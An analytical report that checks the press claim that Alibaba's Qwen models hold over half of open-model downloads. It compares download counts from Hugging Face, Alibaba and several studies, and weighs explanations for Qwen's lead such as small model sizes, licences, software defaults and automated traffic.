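A lifetime total of just over 3 billion is believable, based on a rough estimate from the Hub's figures. Adding the 700 million announced in January to Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.75 billion by the end of July, and another two weeks at the same average pace would bring this to nearly 2.9 billion. However, a total of just over 3 billion leaves surprisingly little for ModelScope and other platforms, given that Alibaba steers users in mainland China to ModelScope.

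If the 3 billion figure covers only six months, those platforms would have to account for much more of it. At its average pace for the year, the Hub would have supplied about 1.75 billion downloads between mid-February and mid-August, leaving at least 1.25 billion for the other platforms. Faster growth on the Hub could reduce that remainder, but probably not to much less than a billion. Alibaba hasn't published a breakdown that would support so many downloads from other platforms. The figure seems somewhat more likely to be a lifetime total, even though the two articles that tie it most directly to Alibaba's announcement both give the period as six months.

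Some coverage also mixed the two counts. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributed the 3 billion to Hugging Face and compared it with Google's and Meta's downloads on the Hub. Rai listed the same numbers together without giving Hugging Face's figure for Qwen. Those numbers give Qwen 13 times as many downloads as Meta, but it had nine times as many when only Hub downloads are counted for both.

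The Next Web attributed the 3 billion figure to Alibaba and called it "about a third larger" than Hugging Face's. It is actually 47% larger, which makes Hugging Face's figure about a third smaller. The gap doesn't show that Alibaba exaggerated, because the company may have counted more platforms, a longer period or both.

### Why one total can't be subtracted from another

| Qwen downloads | Counted by | Period | What the figure covers |
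|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | Qwen team, in eHangzhou | Up to January 2026 | The Hub; choice of models not stated |
| 942.1 million | Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to, probably, 28 February 2026 | The Hub; listed language models, with older data filtered |
| 2.045 billion | Hugging Face | January to July 2026 | The Hub; almost all Qwen repositories |
| Over 3 billion | Alibaba | Six months or lifetime, up to August 2026 | Several platforms; choice of models not stated |

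The 1.1 billion difference between 942.1 million and 2.045 billion does not measure Qwen's downloads between March and July. Hugging Face's count starts in January, so both totals include January and February. The totals also cover different models, and only one total was filtered.

If Alibaba's 3 billion is a lifetime total, most of the 955 million difference between it and 2.045 billion would be downloads from the Hub before 2026, not downloads from ModelScope and other platforms. The 242 million difference between the total announced in January and the 942.1 million is also only a rough measure of growth, because the Qwen team may have counted a different list of models.

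Subtracting one total from another does work within a single series. Lambert and Brand's total rose by 616.7 million downloads between September and March, which is a fair measure of growth on the Hub because they used the same list and the same unfiltered daily record throughout.

No newer download total for Qwen seems to have replaced the August figures by early December. Hugging Face published its autumn review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a summary on a Chinese news site, reported more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, up from 151,448 in August. Qwen3.8-27B had also risen in popularity faster than any other model on Hugging Face, collecting nearly 19,000 likes in under three months.

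## What "over half" is a share of

Qwen had 46% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted up to March 2026, so "over half" is wrong for their cumulative total. It is right for some shorter periods, but far too high if "all open-model downloads" means everything people download from the Hugging Face Hub. The table below divides Qwen's downloads by six different totals, all from Lambert and Brand's data.

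| What Qwen is divided by | Qwen's downloads | Total | Qwen's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tracked models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 942.1 million | 2.04 billion | 46% |
| The same, using the report's larger total | 942.1 million | over 3 billion | 31% at most |
| The 70 models in the report's size rankings, late March 2026 | 856.2 million | 1.77 billion | 48% |
| All tracked models, year to March 2026 | 845 to 942 million | 1.70 billion | 50% to 55% |
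| Qwen and eight other developers, December 2025 | 87.5 million | 148.8 million | 59% |
| Qwen and eight other developers, February 2026 | 153.6 million | 224.8 million | 68% |

The 31% is probably too low because the 942.1 million is a filtered figure and the "over 3 billion" probably isn't. A fair comparison would need Qwen's unfiltered total, which Lambert and Brand don't give.

Their size rankings provide a partial one. In the April version, 17 of the 70 models are from the Llama family, with a total of 508.7 million downloads. That is more than the 476.0 million Lambert and Brand give for the whole family, so the rankings almost certainly use unfiltered counts. Qwen has 25 of the 70 models and 48% of their downloads. Its share of the full "over 3 billion" could be lower, since the rankings leave out more than 1,400 less popular models. To reach half, Qwen would need about 640 million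 more downloads from models outside the top ten in their size class.

The yearly figure has to be estimated, because Lambert and Brand don't give Qwen's total for March 2025. All Chinese models together had 97 million downloads then, so Qwen had between zero and 97 million, and it gained between 845 and 942 million over the following year. In the same period, the total for all tracked models rose by about 1.7 billion, from 339 million to 2.04 billion in March 2026.

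Half of 1.7 billion is about 850 million. Qwen would fall short of that only if it already had more than about 92 million of the 97 million Chinese downloads in March 2025. That would leave about 5 million for DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer, two months after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous worldwide. So Qwen's share for the year was very probably just over half.

### Where "over 50%" came from

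On 10 April, within two days of the report's release, Gizmochina (2026) wrote that Qwen "holds over 50% of total downloads" and gave the family's total as around 942 million. Most readers would take "total downloads" to mean all downloads to date, the one period for which Qwen's share is clearly below half in Lambert and Brand's figures.

Lambert and Brand use ">50%" of downloads once, to describe countries' shares. Neither the April version nor the May revision of their report gives Qwen a share of over half. They divide the history of open models since ChatGPT into a European period led by Mistral, an American one led by Llama 3 and a Chinese one that began in 2025, and write that in each "the respective country was responsible for >50% of downloads". China also accounts for over half of downloads across the whole history, with 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion, or 56%. Lambert and Brand attribute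 most of China's growth to Qwen, so a journalist summarising the report could easily have given Qwen the country's share.

Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, is another possible source, and MENA Startup Digest credited it for the figure. In January 2026 Lambert wrote that Qwen's downloads in December "well outnumber literally every other organization we're tracking combined", which would give Qwen over half of the downloads among the organisations he tracked. But he was describing a single month, and he went on to mention eight competitors, although he was tracking others too.

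The phrase could also have come from the February comparison. If Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as eight competitors combined, it had more than two thirds of the nine developers' total, and "over 50%" would be a cautious way to say so. Each of these explanations is plausible. In each case, the original statement covered only one country, one month or nine developers, and the press version left out that limit.

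### Who the eight other developers are

Lambert and Brand name the eight for December: Meta (counting only its Llama models), DeepSeek, OpenAI, the French company Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. They don't repeat the names for February, but both months appear in the same chart, so the list is presumably the same.

The eight organizations don't include Google, so they can't be the next eight by downloads, as the chart's caption suggests by calling them "the next eight major organizations". Three models from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models, had 64.7 million downloads by late March in Lambert and Brand's size rankings, about twice the 30.7 million they give for Nvidia since August 2025. Microsoft is missing too, although two of its small Florence models had 28.2 million downloads. "Eight other leading developers",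 which is close to the wording in the body of the report, is more accurate.

Leaving out Google inflates Qwen's monthly shares, though probably not by much. Lambert and Brand put downloads of all American models at 723 million. Subtracting their figures for Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM leaves about 114 million for Google, Microsoft and a few smaller companies. Even if Google had all of these and gained them all in the latest year, it would have averaged 9.5 million a month.

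| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen's share among the nine developers | 59% | 68% |
| With 9.5 million downloads added for Google | 55% | 66% |
| With 19 million added for Google | 52% | 63% |

The last row allows for the possibility that Google's downloads grew during the year, as most developers' did. Qwen still has a majority in both months.

A harsher test uses the Hugging Face count that eWeek reported for January to July 2026, in which Google was well ahead of Meta. Google's 418 million downloads average about 60 million a month, probably including many models that Lambert and Brand exclude. Adding all 60 million to the February total would still leave Qwen with a 54% share. Adding them to the December total would cut Qwen's share to 42%, but that comparison is hardly fair because it counts nearly everything Google publishes and only a selected list of Qwen's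 language models.

Besides Google, the list leaves out IBM, Tencent, Baidu and other developers that Lambert and Brand track. If Qwen had less than half of all tracked downloads in February, these missing developers would have needed 82.4 million between them that month. That is implausible because, after subtracting the figures given for Qwen, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Nvidia, only about 260 million downloads remain for everybody else over the full 28 months, and some of those belong to Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, which are already on the list. The missing developers would have had to receive nearly a third of those remaining downloads in one month.

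The margin is smaller in December, when the missing developers would have needed only 26.2 million downloads. That still seems high for them, but it is possible, so Lambert's statement that Qwen outnumbered every other organisation he tracked is probably true.

### Did Qwen3.5 distort February?

Lambert and Brand warn that the gap in February may be exaggerated because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Qwen's downloads were 66.1 million higher than in December, while the other eight developers together gained 9.9 million.

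Direct downloads of the new models can't explain much of this. The report gives download counts for two of them 14 days after release, 751,000 for Qwen3.5-4B and 2.1 million for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Together that is about 2% of Qwen's February total, and some of those downloads may have come after February. If the whole Qwen3.5 series had added 10 million downloads, a generous estimate given these counts, removing them would lower Qwen's share among the nine developers from 68% to 67%.

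Publicity for the Qwen3.5 release could have led people to try older Qwen models, and software projects adding support for the new series may have rerun tests that download the old one. Lambert and Brand don't filter their recent data, so February's count may also include a large burst of automated traffic. December is therefore the safer month to quote, even though its margin is smaller.

### Qwen's share of the whole Hub

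Besides language models, the Hub hosts embedding models and models that recognise speech or label photographs. Many of these are tiny and old, and other software downloads them constantly.

Loïck Bourdois's *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that, as of 1 October 2025, models on the Hub had been downloaded 45.4 billion times since counting began. The 50 most downloaded publishers accounted for 80% of these downloads. Only 9.5% of those publishers' downloads were of decoder-only text generators, the kind of model behind chatbots and most of the Qwen family. About 45% were of older text models that classify or compare passages.

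Qwen made up less than 2% of all downloads ever made from the Hub. Together, the Chinese publishers in the top 50 had 1.9 billion downloads. Alibaba ranked behind the Beijing research institute BAAI, so it had less than half of those, and 81.5% of Alibaba's downloads were for Qwen. That puts Qwen below 780 million downloads.

An all-time share puts Qwen at a disadvantage because the family began in 2023 and grew fastest in 2026. Bourdois also separately examined models with more than a billion parameters, a group dominated by language models. In that group, Alibaba had 20% of the top publishers' downloads and Meta had 23.2%. Individuals who publish compressed copies of other developers' models had another 15.6%, and some of those copies were presumably of Qwen.

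Hugging Face's figures for 2026 rule out a majority for Qwen. From January to July, Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads on the Hub, while Google, Meta and the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 together had about 2.2 billion. So Qwen had at most 48% of the Hub's downloads, even before counting other publishers.

Qwen's real share was much lower. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026*, a company blog post based on April data, covers the 1,000 most downloaded models of every kind. Qwen ranked first among developers, with 399.4 million downloads, or 18.5% of the total. That total would be about 2.16 billion, far too small to be an all-time figure, so the post probably used the Hub's standard 30-day counts. In Bourdois's all-time data, the top 1,000 models accounted for 78% of downloads. If their share was roughly the same in the April data, Qwen's share of the whole Hub was closer to 15%.

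That is still remarkable for one developer, and Qwen is a much bigger part of the Hub than it was in 2025. But a newspaper reader who took "all open-source model downloads" literally would think Qwen's share was more than three times what it is.

### Counting each user once a day

All the shares so far use download counts that include repeated requests from the same person or machine. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), who had access to Hugging Face's internal records, removed many of these repeats in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Hugging Face.

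The count includes at most one download per user, per model, per day. If a test server requested the same model 200 times on Monday and 200 times on Tuesday, it would add two downloads, not 400. The count also excludes every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models account for 97.6% of its downloads.

The study covers about 2.2 billion downloads. Bourdois's total of 45.4 billion, from only weeks after the study's period ended, is about 20 times as large. The two datasets don't match exactly, but most of the difference must come from repeated requests.

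Removing same-day repeats still leaves the daily downloads of a machine that requests a model for years. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small model that Meta published in 2022. The automated tests for the program vLLM downloaded it, although hardly anybody was using it for anything else. To limit the effect of such downloads, the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that people usually move to a better model within a year, while automated systems keep downloading the old one.

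The age limit matters because it removes many downloads of older American models. A later revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports two checks, one with no age limit and one with a six-month limit. Both showed the same broad trend, with downloads becoming less concentrated among a few developers for several years, then more concentrated in 2025. But without a limit, old text and image models made up a far larger share of downloads.

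For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the shares were as follows.

| Publisher's country or type | Share of downloads |
|---|---:|
| Individual users with no organisation | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3.6% |
| India | 3.4% |

China passed the United States for the first time, by a narrow margin. (The paper's discussion section gives the American share as 15.7%, evidently because of rounding.) Over the whole period since 2020, with the same age limit, the United States had 27.5% and China 6.3%.

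Qwen's own account had 4.6%, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6%. This reverses the order in Lambert and Brand's data, where Qwen had several times as many downloads as DeepSeek. Counting each person only once a day could explain some of the reversal, because automated requests inflate the counts of small models most, and small models account for much of Qwen's total. It would also raise DeepSeek's share if many people tried DeepSeek-R1 only once or twice in early 2025.

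The 4.6% understates Qwen's popularity in two ways. First, the leaderboard credits each download to whoever published that copy of the model. The largest publisher, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for use on personal computers. Many of its downloads must have been of Qwen models. But even if every download from lmstudio-community and mlx-community, a similar group with 2.6%, had been of a Qwen model, Qwen's share would have been only 23.6%.

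Second, the study covers every kind of model, including image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Among the most popular models, about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of text-generation models. Dividing 4.6% by a fifth suggests that Qwen's account had very roughly a quarter of text-generation downloads, though the two percentages come from different samples.

Longpre and colleagues' data also stop in August 2025, before Qwen's total in Lambert and Brand's series nearly tripled in six months, so they can't show whether Qwen had half of any market in early 2026. They do show that Qwen's share can depend heavily on how many repeated requests remain in the count. Nobody has published deduplicated shares for the months in which Qwen supposedly passed 50%.

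### The 41% for all Chinese models

In March 2026, three weeks before the ATOM Report came out, Hugging Face published a figure that seems to contradict the press claim. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (Ghosh, Kaffee and colleagues, 2026) reported that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads in the past year. If all Chinese developers together had 41%, Qwen can't have had over half of the same downloads.

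It is less clear which downloads were counted. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a short summary of the findings, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. Together the two countries would have had 77.5%. Yet Ghosh and colleagues also write that models from individuals and groups with no clear country account for about half of all downloads on the platform. In Longpre and colleagues' data for the year to August 2025, such models had 57.6%, which leaves 42.4% for all countries combined.

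The 41% is therefore unlikely to be a share of all downloads on the Hub. Raw download numbers also support this. The Chinese language models on Lambert and Brand's list gained about 1.05 billion downloads in the year to March 2026. If that were 41% of the Hub's downloads, the whole Hub would have had about 2.6 billion that year, but the top 1,000 models alone seem to have had 2.16 billion in a single month. Adding Chinese embedding models would close only a small part of that gap.

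Hugging Face may have left out publishers with no known country, credited repackaged models to their original developers, or counted only recent models. AI World did something close to the last of these. It counted 2025 downloads of popular, recently uploaded models, including each model only for its first year, and found that over 45% were of Chinese models. Its data came from a public website built by Longpre and colleagues' team, which uses ordinary download counts instead of the deduplicated ones. A similar method could well have produced 41%.

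Whatever base the 41% figure uses, Qwen's share of that base can't have been higher that year. Its share of Lambert and Brand's list could have been. Chinese developers had about 62% of the downloads on that list in the year to March 2026, because it excludes the older and smaller models in which American and European publishers are strongest. Qwen's share could also have been above 41% in a single month, since that figure is a yearly average. The two reports can both be right, but neither supports "over half of all open-model downloads".

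### What can be said accurately

The "over half" claim needs to specify a kind of model, a platform and a period. In February 2026, Qwen very probably received more than half of all Hugging Face downloads of the prominent open-weight language models that Lambert and Brand track. It probably received just over half over the year to March 2026, and 46% over the whole period since November 2023.

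## Why Qwen is downloaded more than other models

Qwen's lead comes mostly from its small models. In Lambert and Brand's rankings of the most downloaded models of each size, those with 5 billion parameters or fewer account for about 90% of the gap between Qwen and Meta's Llama. It is harder to say why people and programs download Qwen's small models instead of others. Nobody seems to have surveyed downloaders, so most explanations rest on timing and on comparisons with rivals.

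### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Mistral led in late 2023 with Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Meta took the lead in 2024, when it released Llama 3 in April and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success to its licence and its range of sizes.

Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, has been described as the turning point for Qwen. Developers began choosing it over Llama and Mistral as the starting point for their own models, and Qwen's downloads were growing faster. Meta's release of Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 went badly. Critics soon noticed that Meta had entered a different version from the one it released in Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models had 109 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary graphics card, so people running Llama on one could not upgrade. By May 2026, no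 Llama 4 model was among the ten most downloaded in any size class.

Alibaba released Qwen3, whose smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, about three weeks after Llama 4. In the Audible podcast episode *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, Lambert recalls that many researchers were by then using Qwen2.5 to study reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. After the Llama 4 "fiasco", he says, moving to Qwen3 was an easy decision.

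Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million, though the exact month depends on the counting method. Bourdois's unfiltered counts in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* still had Meta slightly ahead of Alibaba on 1 October among models with over a billion parameters. Based on download rates over the previous ten days, he expected Alibaba to overtake Meta by the end of November.

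Since then, Llama has lost share mostly because downloads of other models have grown. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article on an automated news site, uses the Hub's 30-day download counts and credits copies and modified versions to the developer of the original model. By that method, monthly downloads of Meta's models fell from 50.7 million to 40.8 million in the year to September 2026, while total downloads of all tracked language models rose 2.8-fold. Qwen's share rose from 29% to 51%.

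Those figures imply that Qwen grew from roughly 90 million to 450 million downloads a month. Meta's monthly downloads fell by only 10 million, so people switching away from Llama can't explain much of Qwen's gain. The estimate for Qwen also fits Hugging Face's count. About 38% of the 450 million went to copies in other people's accounts, which leaves about 280 million, close to the monthly average of 292 million that Hugging Face reported for January to July.

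### The models behind the totals

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and the 7–9B class alone accounts for a third. The table shows the total downloads of the ten most downloaded models in each of their size classes, as of 23 May 2026.

| Size class | Downloads of the top ten | Qwen's share | Most downloaded model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
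| Under 1B | 298.9 million | 62% | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) |
| 1–5B | 844.4 million | 81% | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) |
| 7–9B | 649.5 million | 45% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) |
| 10–50B | 275.8 million | 40% | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) |
| 50–100B | 86.9 million | 32% | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) |
| 100–250B | 78.1 million | 20% | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) |
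| Over 250B | 119.2 million | 3% | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) |

Qwen had 56% of the downloads across all seven size classes, up from 48% in the late March rankings. But a Qwen model ranked first only in the two smallest classes, where Qwen had 867 million downloads and Llama had 163 million. Qwen's lead was much smaller among the larger models, with 450 million downloads to Llama's 374 million.

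Lambert and Brand write that Qwen has a significant lead in every size class except models above 250 billion parameters. But the May rankings suggest that its lead ends at around 50 billion. Between 50 and 100 billion parameters, Llama models have 48 million downloads and Qwen models 28 million. In the next larger class, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than twice as many downloads as the four ranked Qwen models combined.

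Although Alibaba has released hundreds of models, five of them account for 54% of Qwen's downloads in these rankings. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct reached 206.8 million downloads about seven months after its release in October 2025, nearly as many as the 227 million Hugging Face counted for Meta in the first seven months of 2026. The 4B and 8B versions of the same model don't make the top ten in their classes, so they must have had fewer than 39.4 million and 30.2 million downloads, respectively. It isn't clear why the smallest version did so much better.

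Lambert and Brand highlight six other small models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B. Including quantized versions, these had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together (32.8 million). But the six models made up only 21% of Qwen's downloads that month. Without them, Qwen would still have had 120.7 million, well above the 71.2 million for the eight developers in the February comparison.

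Much of the rest probably went to Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and to the older Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5 accounts for 53% of Qwen's downloads in the May rankings and Qwen3 for 45%, though all-time totals favour older models.

DeepSeek, by contrast, has few small models but accounts for 47% of all tracked downloads of models above 250 billion parameters. Interconnects noted in January 2026 that four DeepSeek models, two versions each of V3 and R1, were downloaded far more than any of Qwen's large models. Alibaba had barely competed above 250 billion parameters, since the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model had 235 billion.

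Alibaba's first serious attempt at a very large model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 of February 2026, had 6.4 million downloads in its first 90 days. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 at the same age, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 10.4 million and Z.ai's GLM-5 had 8.1 million. Much of DeepSeek's lead among the largest models therefore comes from its early 2025 models, and several Chinese developers are now competing at that size.

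### Why Hugging Face's figures lean further towards small models

According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, models with fewer than a billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads, while those above 100 billion had about 1%. The smallest class has only 13% in the table above, which covers a different collection of models.

According to theCUBE Research, Hugging Face's 83% figure covers every repository that declares a parameter count, including the many tiny embedding models and image classifiers that Lambert and Brand exclude. Qwen accounts for almost none of the downloads of the smallest models. In October 2025, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reported 130 million all-time downloads of models under 100 million parameters from the leading Chinese publishers, compared with 7.05 billion from American ones. The 83% figure and Qwen's strength in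 small language models therefore do not together show that Qwen dominates the Hub.

The summer report also shows that most downloads have little to do with how new or talked about a model is. About 86% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Only one of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 was also among the 25 most liked, and none of them was published that year. Popular models seem to stay popular because software already uses them, which is one reason to doubt explanations of Qwen's lead that rely on recent releases.

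### What explains Qwen's lead?

Direct evidence supports two causes. Alibaba offers models in the small sizes that are downloaded most, and some widely used software requests a Qwen model by default. Permissive licences, frequent releases and good benchmark scores are also plausible causes, but Qwen's rivals share some of these advantages and are still downloaded less.

#### Sizes

A developer who starts with a small Qwen model on a laptop can later move to a larger Qwen model without having to learn how a different family behaves. theCUBE Research argues that this makes a broad family more likely to become a standard than a single very large model. The rankings by model size fit this argument, because Qwen's lead is biggest in the sizes where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Llama 4 offered few or no models.

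Offering small models may be necessary for a lead like Qwen's, but it isn't enough. Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, also came in several small and mid-sized versions. Only two Gemma 3 models appear in the May rankings, with 53.7 million downloads combined.

#### Licences

Alibaba has released most Qwen models since 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, but it put two of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes under stricter terms. The 3B model had a research licence that ruled out commercial use, and the 72B model's licence required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. Comparing these two models with the other sizes can help test whether licensing affects downloads.

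Licence restrictions don't seem to have much effect on Qwen's downloads. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is restricted to research, had 89.4 million downloads by May 2026, fewer than the 1.5B version (175 million) and the 7B version (133.8 million). But among the image-reading Qwen2.5-VL models, the 3B version, also restricted to research, had 80 million downloads, more than the 64.6 million for the freely licensed 7B version. Both 3B models were in the top four in their class.

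Licences can't explain Qwen's lead over its Chinese rivals. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) credits part of DeepSeek-R1's spread to the MIT licence, which is at least as permissive as Apache 2.0. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT, according to eWeek.

Licensing is a more plausible explanation for Qwen's lead over American models. Meta and Google wrote their own terms for Llama and Gemma 3, and Meta makes users log in to the Hub and accept its terms before they can download Llama. Endor Labs, a software security company, lists Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as Apache 2.0 with no login required. Logging in is a small nuisance for someone downloading a model by hand, but a bigger one for someone running automated tests, who has to give every test machine an access key.

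This could help explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has two and a half times as many downloads as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while a Llama model is the most downloaded in the 7–9B class. This is a guess, because the two small models also differ in other ways.

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 in four sizes, up to 31 billion parameters, and replaced its custom terms with Apache 2.0, as Raschka points out in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. This release provides a better test of whether sizes and licences are the main causes of Qwen's lead. If they are, Gemma 4 should be downloaded much more than Gemma 3 was at the same age. The May rankings came too soon after the release to tell.

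#### Frequent releases

Publishing many models doesn't reliably bring downloads, though Qwen does publish many, with 66 in the Qwen3 family alone by Lambert and Brand's count. Hugging Face reports that Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent released eight to nine times as many as before. None of them came close to Qwen in downloads. In 2026 the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia created the most new repositories, with more than 200 each.

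Qwen2.5 still has the largest share in the rankings, so new models do not account for most of Qwen's downloads. Regular releases may help indirectly by giving developers confidence that Alibaba will keep the family up to date and little reason to look elsewhere, but this effect would be hard to see in download data.

#### Benchmark quality

In January 2026 Lambert gave a different main cause in Interconnects, calling intelligence, as measured by benchmarks, the "primary factor" in the adoption of Chinese open models. He treated licences, model sizes and documentation as secondary.

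Model quality may explain why Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads, but it doesn't explain why Qwen is so far ahead of DeepSeek. Lambert compares the best open model from each country, and those are usually very large. Lambert and Brand credit DeepSeek V3, not Qwen, with taking the lead from American models in the Arena ranking in December 2024. The Hub's most downloaded language model has only 2 billion parameters, so users aren't simply choosing the smartest open model.

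Qwen's quality for its size is a more convincing explanation. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) judged IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 to be roughly as good as Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and found only Qwen3-4B clearly better at following instructions and handling several languages. Lambert had also argued that researchers chose Qwen for its mathematics and coding ability. These are informed opinions from people who use the models, but they don't show that better performance caused the downloads.

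The timing suggests that quality matters most when somebody first chooses a model. After that, many people and programs keep using a model that works. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still led its class almost two years after its release, and Qwen2.5 stayed popular long after Qwen3 had outperformed it.

#### Software support and defaults

Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models run in all the common programs, so compatibility doesn't explain why Qwen is downloaded more. Models can also be widely downloaded despite software problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had a difficult launch because they used a new number format and complicated rules for calling tools. Within about two months of the launch, the smaller model had 5.6 million monthly downloads and the larger one had 3.2 million, according to Lambert and Brand.

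Qwen gains a stronger advantage from being the model that software and instructions name by default. vLLM's default model is Qwen3-0.6B. In 2025, introductory examples for TRL, Hugging Face's library for further training of language models, used Qwen2.5-0.5B. Anyone who copied the example downloaded Qwen, whatever they thought of its benchmark scores. No one appears to have counted how many tutorials or test suites use Qwen, so the total effect is unknown.

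Familiarity also encourages researchers to use Qwen. In Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, Lambert writes that technical staff across the industry have become comfortable with Qwen and that researchers have built countless methods and datasets to work with it. A researcher comparing a new method with an older one has good reason to use the same model. Lambert expects that reaching this position with any other model family will take a lot of patience.

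Hugging Face similarly called Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers in its summer report, according to Constellation Research. Hugging Face based this partly on how steadily people made new models from Qwen, even between major releases.

According to Rai, more users produce more modified versions of Qwen, which in turn attract more users. Rai adds that Alibaba distributes Qwen to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud service. This probably increases Qwen's use more than its downloads.

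### Automated traffic

The main objection to Qwen's lead is that much of it comes from automated tests, which tend to use small models, so a large download count might reflect the habits of a few software teams.

A reader of Interconnects argued that download counts would overstate Qwen's use even without automated downloads, because one cloud provider's copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2 might be used more than the copies of a small Qwen model that thousands of hobbyists download to try.

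There is good evidence that some of Qwen's download traffic is abnormal. Lambert and Brand found spikes of 10 million downloads or more for Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the most downloaded language models ever, while the whole Qwen family averaged 5.5 million a day in February 2026. The gap in downloads between the 2B version of Qwen3-VL and the larger versions is also easier to explain if a few automated systems make many of the requests. DeepSeek ranked ahead of Qwen in the deduplicated counts by Longpre and colleagues.

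Downloads have also jumped oddly for DeepSeek V3.2, a large model from another developer. It has 685 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary test machine. It had 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release and 16 million by 23 May 2026, about 12 weeks later. Some of that growth may have come from real users, but a 25-fold rise so long after a launch is unusual. Anyone who discounts Qwen's figures for automated traffic should be willing to discount DeepSeek's too.

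Qwen still has the largest share of downloads of any family when small models are left out. In the May rankings, it has 37% of the downloads of models above 5 billion parameters, compared with 31% for Llama. Above 10 billion parameters, it has 28%, or 158 million downloads, while Llama and OpenAI have about 106 million each. The objection therefore casts doubt on Qwen's majority and the size of its lead, but not on its first place, unless automated traffic also heavily favours Qwen among the larger models.

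#### Is being a default a form of adoption?

Even if much of the download traffic is automated, it may still reflect adoption. theCUBE Research argues that a model has been adopted when it is part of applications and automated workflows that run continuously. For example, a company that uses a small Qwen model to sort its documents every night depends on Qwen more than someone who chats with DeepSeek for an afternoon depends on DeepSeek.

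This reply is strong for automated systems that do useful work but much weaker for tests. For example, vLLM's earlier default model, OPT-125M, gave Meta little influence because hardly anybody was building products or research on it.

Still, a model used as a test default tends to work reliably, because programmers notice quickly when a change breaks it. Unlike OPT, Qwen also has other uses, as the research built on Qwen2.5 shows. But very few people may choose the defaults. If most of Qwen3-0.6B's 108 million downloads came from tests, they might represent a few thousand decisions, and the people who made them could switch models by editing one line.

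#### Data that could settle the dispute

Hugging Face could answer much of this from its server logs, most usefully by counting each model's unique downloaders and comparing Qwen models with models of similar size from other families. If Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B had similar numbers of downloaders but Qwen had far more requests per downloader, repeated traffic would explain the gap. If Qwen also had several times as many downloaders, repeated traffic would be a much weaker explanation.

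The logs would not separate tests from useful automated work as well, because a temporary cloud machine can do either. To tell them apart, researchers would probably have to ask the organisations with the most traffic what they were using the model for.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, also make Qwen's downloads harder to explain. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) describes them as an emerging source of traffic on the Hub. Hugging Face has started publishing data on their requests, but the data depend on agents identifying themselves, and Hugging Face's *agent usage* warns that the data measure activity on the Hub, not each agent's overall popularity. Figures linking agents to model families would show whether agents favour Qwen. If they do, one reason could be that they have seen many Qwen tutorials and choose it by default.

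Outsiders could run a smaller test without access to the logs. When vLLM replaced OPT-125M with Qwen3-0.6B as its default, the change should have affected both models' daily downloads. If downloads of Qwen3-0.6B rose sharply within days while those of Qwen3-1.7B did not, the difference would roughly measure how many downloads one default can produce. Lambert and Brand's daily records may already contain the data needed.

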